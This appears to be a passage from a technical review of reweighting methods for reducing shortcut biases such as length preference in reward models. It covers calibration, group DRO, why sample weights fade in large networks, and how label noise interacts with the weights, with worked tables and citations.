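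Xiong and colleagues proved that when two labels are equally common, as in preference pairs, and the shortcut model's calibration error passes a threshold, further error makes the debiased model choose the right label less often. The threshold tends to be lower when even an unbiased judge would be uncertain of the true label. Human preferences are often uncertain, so calibration should matter more for reward models than for object recognition. In image classification, calibrating the shortcut model gave inconsistent gains.

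They also tested two ways of calibrating a shortcut model before using it to compute inverse-probability weights. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw scores by one constant, which changes its confidence but not its predictions. Dirichlet calibration fits a more flexible correction, which can also change the predictions. The first two rows of the table show results for checking claims against evidence, with a shortcut model that saw only the claim. The last two show results for the HANS sentence pairs, first with a shortcut model that used word overlap and then with one that didn't require anyone to name the bias. The figures are percentage accuracies averaged over five runs.

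| Test set | Ordinary training | Weights, no calibration | Weights, temperature scaling | Weights, Dirichlet calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 56.5 | 60.8 | 61.5 | 63.8 |
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | 63.9 | 65.2 | 65.4 | 68.2 |
| HANS, word-overlap model | 61.2 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| HANS, no named bias | 61.2 | 64.7 | 65.8 | 68.2 |

Weighting helped even without calibration. Dirichlet calibration added 1.0 to 3.5 points, but it also made the shortcut models more accurate, so better confidence may not explain the whole gain. Temperature scaling is a cleaner test because it doesn't change the predictions, and it added only 0.2 to 1.1 points. On FEVER it barely reduced the calibration error, from 7.1 to 6.2, compared with 1.7 for the Dirichlet method, so the small gains on that dataset fit the theory but are a weak test of it.

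LfF's shortcut model is uncalibrated by design because it is trained with the GCE loss. In the 80/20 example, balancing weights based on that model would give the conflicting pairs about 96% of the total weight. Relative difficulty is bounded but still gives them 94% at the start of training, so bounding the weights doesn't prevent overcorrection when the shortcut model is this overconfident.

Memorisation is a more extreme form of overconfidence. Puli and colleagues point out that a shortcut model that has memorised its training data gives every observed label a probability of 1, so all the weights are equal and the bias remains. They address this with cross-fitting, which divides the data into several parts and computes the weights for each part with a model trained on the others. Li and colleagues get much the same protection by training for only one epoch.

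### Overlap

Balancing also requires overlap, meaning that each value of the shortcut must occur with each label. If the longer answer always won, the data would contain no conflicting pairs, and no choice of weights could create them.

Having very few conflicting pairs is nearly as bad. When 99% of pairs are aligned, the single conflicting pair in each 100 gets a weight of 50, and the effective number of pairs falls to 4 per 100. One wrong label can then do a lot of damage. POVID is a more extreme case, because text alone fails on only about one pair in 200. Balancing would give each of these pairs a weight of about 100, and together they would have half the total weight.

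One alternative is to discard the pairs with the worst overlap. Length predicted SHP preferences more reliably when the two answers differed more in length. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues therefore dropped every pair in which one answer was more than twice as long as the other, leaving 110,000 of 199,000 pairs, and then trained a policy with DPO. Its average answer shrank from 108.8 words to 56.6, while its accuracy on held-out preferences fell by only 0.11 points. This shows that much of the length effect can be removed with little loss of accuracy, though they did not test whether people preferred the shorter answers.

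### The information argument

The argument that Li and colleagues give for their weight uses conditional entropy, which is the average loss of the best possible predictor. Let H(Y | T) be the uncertainty about the label Y given the text T, and let H(Y | T, V) be the uncertainty that remains when the image V is also available. The share of the uncertainty that the image removes is

ρ = [H(Y | T) − H(Y | T, V)] / H(Y | T)

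Li and colleagues assume that the trained text branch's loss L_t is close to H(Y | T) and that the main branch's loss L is close to H(Y | T, V), which equals (1 − ρ) H(Y | T). Substituting these into the weight gives

L_t / (L_t + L) ≈ H(Y | T) / [H(Y | T) + (1 − ρ) H(Y | T)] = 1 / (2 − ρ)

The result is 0.5 when the image adds nothing and rises to 1 when the image fully determines the answer. They conclude that pairs that depend more on the image get higher weights.

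The algebra is correct for a whole dataset, but the conclusion is about single pairs. In the 80/20 example, length takes the place of the text, and the rest of the answer takes the place of the image. The length-only model's average loss is 0.50. If the main model's loss is 0.1 on every pair, ρ = 0.8 and the formula gives 0.83. The actual weights are 0.69 for aligned pairs and 0.94 for conflicting ones, and their average, 0.74, also differs from the formula's value.

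Computing the entropy separately for each text would not solve this. An entropy averages over the possible labels, so it is the same whether people chose the longer answer or the shorter one. The weight is useful against bias because it depends on which answer people chose, which lets it separate aligned pairs from conflicting ones. The entropy argument does not account for this dependence.

It also can't account for weights below 0.5, because extra information never increases the entropy. Individual weights can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and one of the earlier hypothetical pairs had a weight of 0.03.

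The assumption about losses is weakest during training, which is when the algorithm uses the weights. Both branches start with a loss of about 0.69, so the weight is about 0.5 regardless of how informative the images are. If the main branch later reached zero loss on every pair, perhaps by memorising the labels, every weight would be 1 and the pairs would count equally again. The formula would then give ρ = 1 even if the model had not used the images. The main branch also minimises a weighted loss, so its unweighted loss need not approach the entropy.

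Finally, ρ is a share of the uncertainty that the text leaves, not an amount. On POVID, the text leaves very little uncertainty, but the image could remove nearly all of it. ρ would then be close to 1 even though the dataset hardly requires the images.

### Usable information in a single pair

A pointwise measure avoids the problem with averages. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, built on a measure of how much information a particular family of models can extract from an input. Encrypting a sentence, for example, doesn't destroy the information it contains about the writer's mood, but it makes that information unusable to an ordinary classifier. To apply this to single examples, they defined pointwise V-information (PVI):

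PVI = log₂ p(correct label, with the input) − log₂ p(correct label, without the input)

The two probabilities come from separately trained models. The average PVI over a dataset is its usable information, which can't be negative, but the PVI of a single example is negative when the input lowers the probability of the given label.

One can apply the same idea to the image by comparing the main branch with the text branch. The usable information that the image adds to a pair is then (L_t − L)/ln 2 bits. Dividing L_t − L by L_t gives a share for that pair, ρᵢ, and

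L_t / (L_t + L) = 1 / (2 − ρᵢ)

This equation is exact. Since ρᵢ can take any value from minus infinity to 1, the weights now cover the whole range from 0 to 1. The table applies the equation to the four hypothetical pairs that illustrated the two-branch algorithm earlier.

| Pair | Text branch's probability for the chosen answer | Main branch's probability | Information added by the image (bits) | ρᵢ | Weight |
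|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text misleads | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Both branches equally sure | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Text is enough | 0.95 | 0.70 | −0.44 | −6.0 | 0.13 |
| Text is enough, main branch is wrong | 0.95 | 0.20 | −2.25 | −30 | 0.03 |

With this repair, a pair counts more when the image removes a larger share of the text branch's loss. The repair does not justify the weight, because the equation only rewrites the weight's definition. A proof would have to show that training with these weights produces a better reward model.

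Using a share also remains questionable. An image that reduces the loss from 2 to 0.2 adds 2.6 bits, and one that reduces it from 0.02 to 0.002 adds only 0.026 bits, yet both pairs get a weight of 0.91. This probably does little harm in practice, because a pair with a loss of 0.002 has almost no effect on the training update.

Estimating PVI properly requires held-out data, since a model can lower its loss on a training pair by memorising the label. Even then, overfitting affects the estimate. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained four language models for ten epochs on SNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. By the end, the estimated information was at its lowest for all four, although accuracy had fallen only slightly from its peak. The models had become less certain of correct labels long before they began predicting wrong ones.

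PVI is also more reliable on some tasks than on others. On SNLI, different models' estimates for the same examples correlated above 0.80. On CoLA, a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, the correlations were between 0.40 and 0.65. Preference data may be closer to CoLA, or worse, because they contain little usable information. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues used T5 to measure usable information and found 0.969 bits in SNLI but only 0.025 in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset labelled by GPT-4.

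Weighting pairs by PVI can even do the opposite of a debiasing weight. Zhang, Behzad and colleagues removed preference pairs with negative PVI, meaning that the whole text made the given label less likely. On a dataset about harmless answers, this removed 18% of pairs and raised a DPO policy's preference accuracy from 60.4% to 64.6%, while removing the same number at random raised it only to 60.7%. On UltraFeedback, removing almost half the pairs changed accuracy by less than one percentage point.

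However, if the model that computes PVI has learned a shortcut, many of the pairs with negative values will be bias-conflicting, and filtering them out removes the evidence that could correct the bias. The accuracy figures might not show the resulting harm because the test pairs came from the same datasets as the training pairs. Relative difficulty partly avoids this problem because it measures what the main model adds to the shortcut model rather than how predictable the label is overall.

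### Distributionally robust optimisation

Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model for the worst case over a set of possible data distributions. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, defined that set by dividing the training data into known groups, such as aligned and conflicting pairs, and allowing any mixture of them. The worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest average loss, so the method, group DRO, chooses the model parameters θ to minimise

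max over g of L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss on group g. In practice it keeps a weight q_g for each group. At each step it multiplies the weight of the sampled group by exp(η L_g), where η is a small constant and L_g comes from the current examples. It then rescales the weights to sum to 1 and updates the model on the weighted loss. Groups that the main model still finds difficult therefore gain weight.

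If a reward model can use only length, group DRO and balancing give the same answer. The larger of the two group losses is lowest when length has no effect and both losses are 0.69. With real models the two methods can differ, because one group may be harder to learn than another even when both have the same weight. Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with balancing by weights inversely proportional to group size. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

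| Dataset | Ordinary training | Inverse group size | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| CelebA | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

Balancing achieved most of the gain on the two image datasets but failed on MultiNLI, where it apparently emphasised a rare group at the expense of the others. Weighting groups equally therefore does not always make the model perform equally well on them. Group DRO needed strong regularisation to keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly.

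Li and colleagues describe the link between this method and theirs as conceptual, with each pair treated as its own group. They hypothesise that a pair's probability in the worst case depends on how poorly its label can be predicted from text alone. They assert without proof that their weights correlate positively with the best weights for reducing the worst-case loss. As support, they cite the smaller accuracy gap between datasets after reweighting. This is good evidence that the weights help, but the same improvement would also follow from the balancing argument.

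If each pair is treated as a group, the worst mixture puts all the weight on the single pair with the highest loss, which might be mislabelled. Puli and colleagues warn that group DRO encourages a model to memorise its training data when the groups are this small.

Group DRO raises a group's weight when the main model's loss on that group is high, whereas relative difficulty, L_t/(L_t + L), falls as the main model's loss L rises for a given L_t. The next table applies the 80/20 example to four possible states of the main model, using a length-only shortcut model with a loss of 0.22 on aligned pairs and 1.61 on conflicting ones. The third column is the relative difficulty of a conflicting pair divided by that of an aligned pair.

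| State of the main model | Its losses (aligned, conflicting) | Ratio of weights | Group that gains weight under group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the length-only model | 0.22, 1.61 | 1.0 | Conflicting |
| Partly biased towards long answers | 0.40, 1.00 | 1.7 | Conflicting |
| No length bias | 0.69, 0.69 | 2.9 | Neither |
| Biased towards short answers | 1.00, 0.40 | 4.4 | Aligned |

The correlation Li and colleagues assert holds in the second row, where both methods favour the conflicting pairs, but it fails at the extremes. Relative difficulty corrects least when the bias is strongest, and it favours the conflicting pairs most after the model has overshot. The Bradley–Terry loss still pushes the model back, but the sample weights work against this correction.

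A fixed set of weights that leads to the lowest worst-case loss may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues proved that such weights exist if the loss is convex, but the losses of neural networks aren't convex. Sagawa and colleagues also constructed a counterexample with two data points and a non-convex loss. The lowest possible worst-case loss was 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights led to a model with a worst-case loss of 1.0. Even when such weights exist, finding them is as hard as solving the worst-case problem itself.

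Weighting by relative difficulty may work better if it does not closely resemble robust optimisation. CVaR DRO, which trains on the highest-loss examples, is closer to a worst-case method for single examples, but it had lower worst-group accuracy than LfF on three of the four datasets in the earlier comparison.

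## Whether sample weights still matter in large networks

Reweighting can only help if changing the sample weights changes the trained model, which may not happen in a network large enough to fit every training pair. Sample weights affect which pairs the network prioritizes when it can't fit them all, but once it ranks every pair correctly, it no longer has to fit some at the expense of others. Proofs for linear models and experiments with larger networks confirm that the weights can then lose nearly all their effect. Whether this happens in reward models depends mainly on how long they train.

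### Why the effect fades

Take a reward model with only two features, whose margin is

m = a × (difference in length) + b × (difference in quality)

where each difference is the chosen answer's value minus the rejected one's. Of 100 pairs, 80 are bias-aligned, with a difference of 1 in both length and quality. The other 20 are bias-conflicting, with differences of −1 in length and 2 in quality, as if people chose a shorter answer only when it was much better. These data are separable, meaning that some choice of a and b ranks every pair correctly.

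The Bradley–Terry loss never reaches zero, so training on separable data keeps lowering it by making a and b larger. Only the ratio a/b affects which answer scores higher. The table shows this ratio during training, with a weight w on the conflicting pairs.

| Quality coefficient b | Margin of an aligned pair (w = 4) | a/b with w = 1 | a/b with w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (first step) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
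| 2 | 2.4 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 6.8 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 14.3 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| No limit | No limit | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A weight of 4 balances the two groups and at first removes the length bias completely, but the bias later returns. When the margin m is large, the loss is close to e^(−m), and multiplying it by a weight w gives w e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w)). The weight therefore acts like subtracting log w from the margin. For a weight of 4, this is about 1.39, which is large relative to a margin of 2 but negligible relative to a margin of 100.

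Every positive w leads to the same limit, the maximum-margin direction, which is the direction of (a, b) that makes the smallest margin as large as possible for coefficients of a given overall size. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* Weighting a pair is like adding copies of it, and copies leave the smallest margin unchanged. Convergence to this direction is an example of implicit bias, the tendency of gradient descent to approach one particular solution among the many that fit the data.

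The fading is very slow in this example. At a fixed learning rate, going from b = 5 to b = 10 takes about 1,800 times as many steps as reaching b = 5. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that for any weights between fixed positive bounds, linear models trained on separable data approach the maximum-margin direction at a rate of 1/log t, where t is the number of steps. Weights that emphasise the examples with the smallest margins only speed up the approach.

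### Evidence from larger networks

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested the idea on nonlinear networks. They trained an image classifier for 1,000 epochs on 5,000 photographs of cats and 5,000 of dogs, with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected its predictions early in training, but by the end, the share of test images it labelled as dogs had no clear relation to them.

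Networks trained with different sample weights also mostly agreed on individual images. On average, 82% gave the same label, compared with 78% of networks trained with the same weights but different random starts. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the 82% comes from majority votes over nine runs, which are less noisy than single runs.

The effect of the weights also faded when they trained BERT to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. But the predictions of models with extreme weights took more than 100 epochs to stabilise, and developers usually fine-tune BERT for three or four. Reversing 5% of the labels in the cat and dog data did not preserve the effect of the weights, because the network could memorise the reversed labels too.

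When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the network predicted that class less often, and reweighting the remaining examples could not undo this lasting effect. Discarding can remove the examples that determine the maximum-margin boundary, which no positive weight can do.

Changing the weights during training does not avoid the problem. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that recompute the weights at every step, including group DRO. (ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary training.) It begins with a linear model that has more parameters than training examples and is trained with a squared loss. Each training step adds a combination of the training inputs to the parameters. Only one set of parameters reachable this way fits every label, so every weighting scheme that reaches zero training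 error ends with those parameters.

They proved a similar result for very wide networks with squared loss, provided the sample weights settle at positive values. For the logistic loss, which reward models use, their result without regularisation covers only linear models. In their main demonstration, a linear classifier trained on only six images of digits ended with the same parameters under ordinary training, fixed weights and group DRO.

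The results apply to only some of the methods described earlier. DynaCF keeps every weight at or above 0.1, so it meets the condition in the linear logistic case that weights stay above zero. Patterning, however, swaps the answers in any pair whose weight is negative. This changes what the model has to fit, so the theorems do not rule out a lasting effect.

### Early stopping and regularisation

All these results are for models trained until they fit the data, so an obvious response is to prevent that fit. Sagawa and colleagues compared ordinary training with group DRO when training to convergence, with a strong L2 penalty on large parameters, and with early stopping. The table gives worst-group test accuracy in per cent.

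| Dataset and method | To convergence | Strong L2 penalty | Early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ordinary | 60.0 | 21.3 | 6.7 |
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 76.9 | 84.6 | 86.0 |
| CelebA, ordinary | 41.1 | 37.8 | 25.0 |
| CelebA, group DRO | 41.1 | 86.7 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI, ordinary | 65.7 | – | 66.0 |
| MultiNLI, group DRO | 66.4 | – | 77.7 |

At convergence, every model fitted at least 99% of its training data, and group DRO made almost no difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. On Waterbirds it still raised worst-group accuracy by 17 points, so weights can have some effect even when a network fits almost all of its training data. Regularisation without reweighting sharply lowered worst-group accuracy on both image datasets, because the models no longer fitted the rare groups well.

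MultiNLI is the closest of the three to reward modelling because the model was a fine-tuned BERT. Early stopping made group DRO effective on MultiNLI, but stronger L2 penalties did not help. In Byrd and Lipton's experiments, an L2 penalty restored some of the effect of weights, but dropout did not. A replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found that L2 penalties helped only when the training classes were balanced. Zhai and colleagues proved that for very wide networks, a weighted model stays close to an unweighted one if the penalty is too weak to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data.

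In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain what weights do before their effect fades. They trained a small network on images of four digits, two with 100 images each and two with 10 each. Under ordinary training, the network separated the two common digits by step 40, common from rare digits by step 150, and the two rare digits at step 183. With weights, it made progress on all these distinctions together by about step 70. In their simplified mathematical model, weighted and unweighted training reach the same end state, but with weights the model learns all the distinctions at the same speed.

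This fits Nam and colleagues' finding that networks learn harmful shortcuts first. Weights could help a reward model learn about quality before training ends, even if they have no effect in the long run. However, Zhao and Thrampoulidis studied rare classes rather than shortcuts. Zhai and colleagues also caution that early stopping does not always solve the problem, citing benchmarks of realistic tasks on which reweighting methods still did not significantly beat ordinary training.

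### Changing the loss or retraining the last layer

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues blame the shape of the loss. They replaced its exponential tail with a polynomial one:

loss = 1 / (m − β + 1)^α for m ≥ β

For margins below β, the loss has an ordinary convex form. Weighting an exponential loss subtracts a constant from the margin, which matters less as margins grow. Weighting 1/m^α instead divides the margin by w^(1/α), which matters just as much when margins are large. In the two-feature example with α = 1, the ratio a/b then tends to 0.25 when w = 4 and to exactly 0 when w = 16, rather than to 0.50 in both cases.

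They tested the loss on cats and dogs in a 10:1 ratio and on a small sample of CelebA, training every network until it fitted all its training data. Weights had little effect with cross-entropy but raised accuracy with the polynomial loss, which beat weighted cross-entropy by up to 9%. Weights larger than the usual inverse frequencies worked even better. Early stopping improved both losses, but the polynomial loss was still significantly better on cats and dogs. A reward model could use the same loss, but σ(m) would no longer estimate the probability that people prefer the chosen answer.

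Another option is to freeze most of the network and retrain only its last layer. This layer has far fewer parameters, so it often cannot fit every example, and the weights keep their effect. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out the best weight for a rare class under simplifying assumptions, including squared loss and normally distributed features. If π is the rare class's share of the data, R = (1 − π)/π is the usual balancing weight, and δ is the number of features divided by the number of examples, the best weight is

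w = R + (R − 1) × δ / (2π − δ)

With π = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the usual weight is 4, but the best weight is 7. If δ is at least 2π, no finite weight can equalise the errors on the two classes.

Reward models usually have enough data for the correction to be small. With 4,096 features and 80,000 pairs, δ is about 0.05. If the formula also held for conflicting pairs that make up 40% of the data, the best weight would be 1.53 instead of 1.5. The bigger limitation is that last-layer retraining can only use features the model has already learned. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023) tested the approach on medical data, retraining on a small set with balanced groups, and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but that the models remain susceptible to misleading cues.

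### Do reward models fit every pair?

Contradictory labels can stop the weights from fading. Suppose that 10% of the labels in each group of the two-feature example are reversed. An aligned pair becomes conflicting when its label is reversed, and a conflicting pair becomes aligned. No values of a and b can now rank every pair correctly, so the coefficients stop growing and settle at

b = 1.46, a = 0.73 − log w

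The shift of log w is now permanent, because the margins no longer grow large enough to make it negligible. Without weights, a/b is still 0.50, but w = 4 gives a = −0.65, which is a bias towards short answers. Setting w ≈ 2.1 would remove the length bias. Xu and colleagues proved the general version for linear models, showing that the weights determine the solution on the part of the data that a model cannot separate.

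A large reward model has many more features than this. Two real pairs are almost never identical, so the model could memorise both labels even when they reflect contradictory preferences, as Byrd and Lipton's network did with the reversed labels. Noisy labels therefore preserve the effect of sample weights only if training ends before the model memorises those labels.

Reward models are usually trained briefly. *RLBFF* (2025) describes training Bradley–Terry models for one epoch because they tend to overfit after that. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, notes a "catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch over the same data". Its developers trained their reward model for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality samples before using another 350,000 high-quality ones. Li and colleagues also trained their multimodal reward models for one epoch.

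There are exceptions, such as *Skywork-Reward* (2024), which reports two epochs on 80,000 pairs. Malik and colleagues found that a second epoch improved accuracy in some configurations, while a third brought no strong benefit. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) proposes updating the labels with the model's own predictions after each epoch so that training can run longer. These runs are still far shorter than the hundreds of epochs in the image experiments.

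The number of epochs is only a rough guide to how well a model fits its data. Singhal and colleagues found that most margins stayed near zero over several epochs, which is far from fitting every pair. By contrast, a model trained on POVID for one epoch got every test pair right. The effect of the weights may therefore fade much sooner on POVID, which could be a second reason Li and colleagues' method gained least there.

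DynaCF provides the most direct evidence. Liu, Miao and colleagues reported gains on RM-Bench's Hard comparisons that came from positive weights alone, so the weights clearly mattered when training ended.

### Recent results from language models

Recent work on fine-tuning language models also finds that sample weights affect results, though not always for the better. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that weighting examples by difficulty or value speeds convergence and improves final performance. *DataFlex* (2026) cites similar gains from giving more weight to examples with higher loss.

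In *Filter-then-Weight* (2026), adding a weighting stage based on raw gradients made performance worse. The stage became useful when the calculation accounted for how the optimiser rescales gradients. Allowing negative weights destabilised training.

*PriFT* (2026) examines a method that weights each token by the probability the model currently gives it. The weights changed rapidly at the start of fine-tuning and reinforced the model's existing tendencies. Weights from a separate frozen model worked worse after that model had been trained on as few as 2,000 samples. These results concern text generation rather than preference pairs, but they show that weights still have an effect, since they can make a model worse.

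Language models can still be trained to the point where theory predicts that the effect of sample weights fades. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports near-perfect memorisation after 16 epochs, whether the training set had 200 examples or 3,200. Performance on downstream tasks kept improving with more epochs, so developers may have good reasons to train that long. If reward models were also trained for many epochs, the objection to reweighting would become more serious.

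### An experiment that would decide the question

No published experiment appears to measure how the effect of sample weights on a reward model changes with the number of epochs. One could train the same model for 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 epochs, with and without a fixed set of positive weights. The weights should be fixed because weights based on relative difficulty become more equal as the main model improves, which would look the same as weights losing their effect with longer training. Each training length would need its own learning-rate schedule and several random starts.

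The main measurement would be how much the weights narrow the gap between Easy and Hard accuracy on RM-Bench, plotted against the share of training pairs the model ranks correctly. Accuracy on held-out pairs would show when a developer would normally stop training. If the weights lost their effect only after that point, the objection would matter little in practice. If they lost it before then, developers would have to stop sooner, discard pairs instead of weighting them, or change the loss.

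## Telling difficult pairs from wrongly labelled ones

When a reward model's ranking of a pair differs from the label, either the ranking is wrong, perhaps because the model relies on a shortcut, or the label is. A method that gives more weight to such pairs may therefore give more weight to annotators' errors and make the model worse. This risk depends on how many labels are wrong and whether the method emphasises the mislabelled pairs.

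### How many labels are wrong

To motivate DORM, Zhang and colleagues cite noise rates of 19–37% in crowd workers' preferences and 20–40% across many tasks, but the original sources measured something different.

The first figure comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had 58 people, mostly graduate students whom they counted as experts, compare chatbots' answers to 80 questions. For the first answer in each conversation, two people agreed 81% of the time when both picked a winner and 63% of the time when a tie counted as a third verdict, so they disagreed 19% and 37% of the time. Two people can disagree without either being wrong. The vote counts imply that about two thirds of the disagreements in the 37% involve a tie.

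The second figure comes from *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024). The paper's table of noise rates has only one entry for human labels, the same 19–37%. The other entries are for AI judges and trained reward models.

Newer studies also find substantial disagreement. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), specialists agreed on the better answer 75% of the time in dietetics and 72% in mental health. In *PRBench* (2025), experts judged a narrower question, whether an answer met each item in a marking scheme. Cohen's kappa between two experts was 0.589 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). This task depends less on taste than choosing the better answer does, so some of the disagreement probably comes from mistakes or different readings of the criteria.

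Annotator disagreement gives a rough estimate of the error rate. If every pair has a right answer and two annotators independently make mistakes with probability e, they disagree with probability 2e(1 − e). A disagreement rate of 19% then implies that each is wrong about 11% of the time, and 27% implies about 16%. The true error rate is lower if some disagreements are matters of taste, and higher if annotators make the same mistakes, such as preferring an answer because it is long, since shared mistakes produce no disagreement.

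When a person's choice differed from GPT-4's, Zheng and colleagues showed the person GPT-4's judgement. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases but were willing to change their own choice in only 34%. They often kept their choice while accepting that the opposite one was reasonable, which looks more like taste than error. Some who were willing to switch may simply have deferred to GPT-4.

Training should treat differences in taste and labelling errors separately. If 70% of people prefer the first answer, the correct Bradley–Terry margin is log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85, and the model needs the 30% of dissenting labels to learn it. Discarding them as errors would make the model too confident. If the dissenting labels are mistakes, the margin should be larger.

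### Where random errors collect

Random errors make up a larger share of bias-conflicting pairs than of bias-aligned pairs. Suppose annotators reverse 10% of labels at random, and the longer answer wins 80 of 100 pairs after these reversals. The longer answer must then be better in 87.5 pairs. Reversing a tenth of those puts 8.75 wrong labels among the 20 conflicting pairs, while the 80 aligned pairs contain only 1.25.

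The table repeats this calculation for other strengths of the shortcut. The last column gives the share of total weight that falls on wrong labels when the conflicting and aligned groups have equal weight. Without reweighting, that share is 10% in every row.

| Pairs won by the longer answer (%) | Wrong labels among conflicting pairs (%) | Wrong labels among aligned pairs (%) | Weight on wrong labels after balancing (%) |
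|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 16 | 6 | 11 |
| 70 | 25 | 4 | 14 |
| 80 | 44 | 2 | 23 |
| 90 | 100 | 0 | 50 |

The objection is therefore weak when the shortcut is mild. In the open datasets discussed earlier, the longer answer wins 56–63% of pairs, so balancing by length would barely increase the influence of random errors. But the objection is decisive when the shortcut is very strong, as on POVID, where a text-only model fails on about one pair in 200. A labelling error rate of 0.5% could account for all of those failures.

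Emphasising the conflicting pairs reduces the influence of labelling errors that follow the shortcut. If annotators tend to choose long answers by mistake, for example, most of the wrong labels are among the aligned pairs, which then get less weight.

Gao, Alon and Metzler measured how wrong labels affect policies trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO). They used a large reward model as the source of correct labels, added errors, and measured how often the trained policy beat its starting point (its win rate). When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, another 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Random reversals, errors concentrated on close pairs and errors from a noisy reward model did similar harm, but none of these error types was designed to follow a shortcut.

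Zhang and colleagues compared DORM with ordinary training for reward models, reversing up to 10,000 of 50,000 training labels. Both methods had 10,000 clean examples, which DORM used for validation and ordinary training used as extra training data. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 66.8% to 62.0% with ordinary training and from 69.5% to 65.6% with DORM. DORM's lead grew from 2.7 points to 3.6, so most of it existed before they reversed any labels.

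### Two pairs with the same losses

A correctly labelled pair and a wrongly labelled one can have the same losses, and therefore the same relative difficulty. The length-only shortcut model from the earlier 80/20 example gives the longer answer a probability of 0.8. Its loss is 1.61 whenever the label favours the shorter answer, whether that answer is better or the longer one is better and the annotator clicked on the wrong one.

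If the main model also relies on length, its loss is 1.61 on both pairs too, so both get a weight of 0.5. No formula that uses only the two models' losses can distinguish the pairs.

The losses on the two pairs diverge once the main model learns to judge quality. Suppose the loss is then 0.22 on the correctly labelled pair and 4.0 on the wrongly labelled one, for which the model confidently predicts the opposite label. The last column of the table shows the weight multiplied by the ordinary update factor, 1 − σ(m).

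| State of the main model | Pair | Main model's loss | Weight | Weighted update factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing | Either | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Follows length | Either | 1.61 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Judges quality | Correct label | 0.22 | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Judges quality | Wrong label | 4.0 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

Relative difficulty limits the damage from a wrong label only late in training, once the model's predictions contradict that label. At the start, when the model is learning which features to use, the wrong label has as much influence as the correct one. At the end, the wrong label still has the larger update factor, 0.28 compared with 0.18, but ordinary training would give factors of 0.98 and 0.20.

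This protection fails if the main model never learns to judge quality. If it instead relies on length with growing confidence, its loss rises on both pairs, and the formula reduces the weight of both the correct label and the wrong one.

### Evidence for clear or easy pairs

Several studies recommend the opposite of emphasising failures, but they define a good pair in different ways.

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, studied reward models directly. They trained a reward model on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, measured the gap between its scores for the two answers in each pair, and trained a new model only on pairs with large gaps. With three base models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, this filtering improved both "calibrated accuracy" and the policies trained with the reward models. Calibrated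 accuracy is the accuracy that a model's margins predict, so it can rise just because the margins grow. The improvement in the policies is stronger evidence, although GPT-4 judged them.

Lin and colleagues also had GPT-4 relabel 512 pairs 12 times each. GPT-4's labels matched the original ones less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, compared with 83% in the fifth with the largest gaps. Judged against GPT-4's labels, the original labels on small-gap pairs contain very little information.

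However, the gap is an absolute value. The filter therefore keeps a bias-conflicting pair that the first model ranks wrongly with a margin of −3, just as it keeps a pair ranked correctly with a margin of 3. The results support removing pairs that a reward model scores almost equally, but they are not evidence against giving more weight to pairs that it ranks wrongly by a large margin.

Lin and colleagues' theoretical argument is less convincing. It compares the loss for the recorded label with the average loss over repeated labelling. If p is the probability that people choose the recorded winner and m is the margin, the two losses differ by (1 − p)|m|. Lin and colleagues average the squares of 1 − p and |m| separately and conclude that pairs with p close to 1 are best. But their method estimates p as σ(m), so the two factors are not independent. A pair with m = 0 has p = 0.5 and a difference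 of zero, while the difference is largest at a margin of about 1.3. Comparing gradients would support their conclusion better, since the gradients differ in proportion to 1 − p, which is largest for evenly matched pairs.

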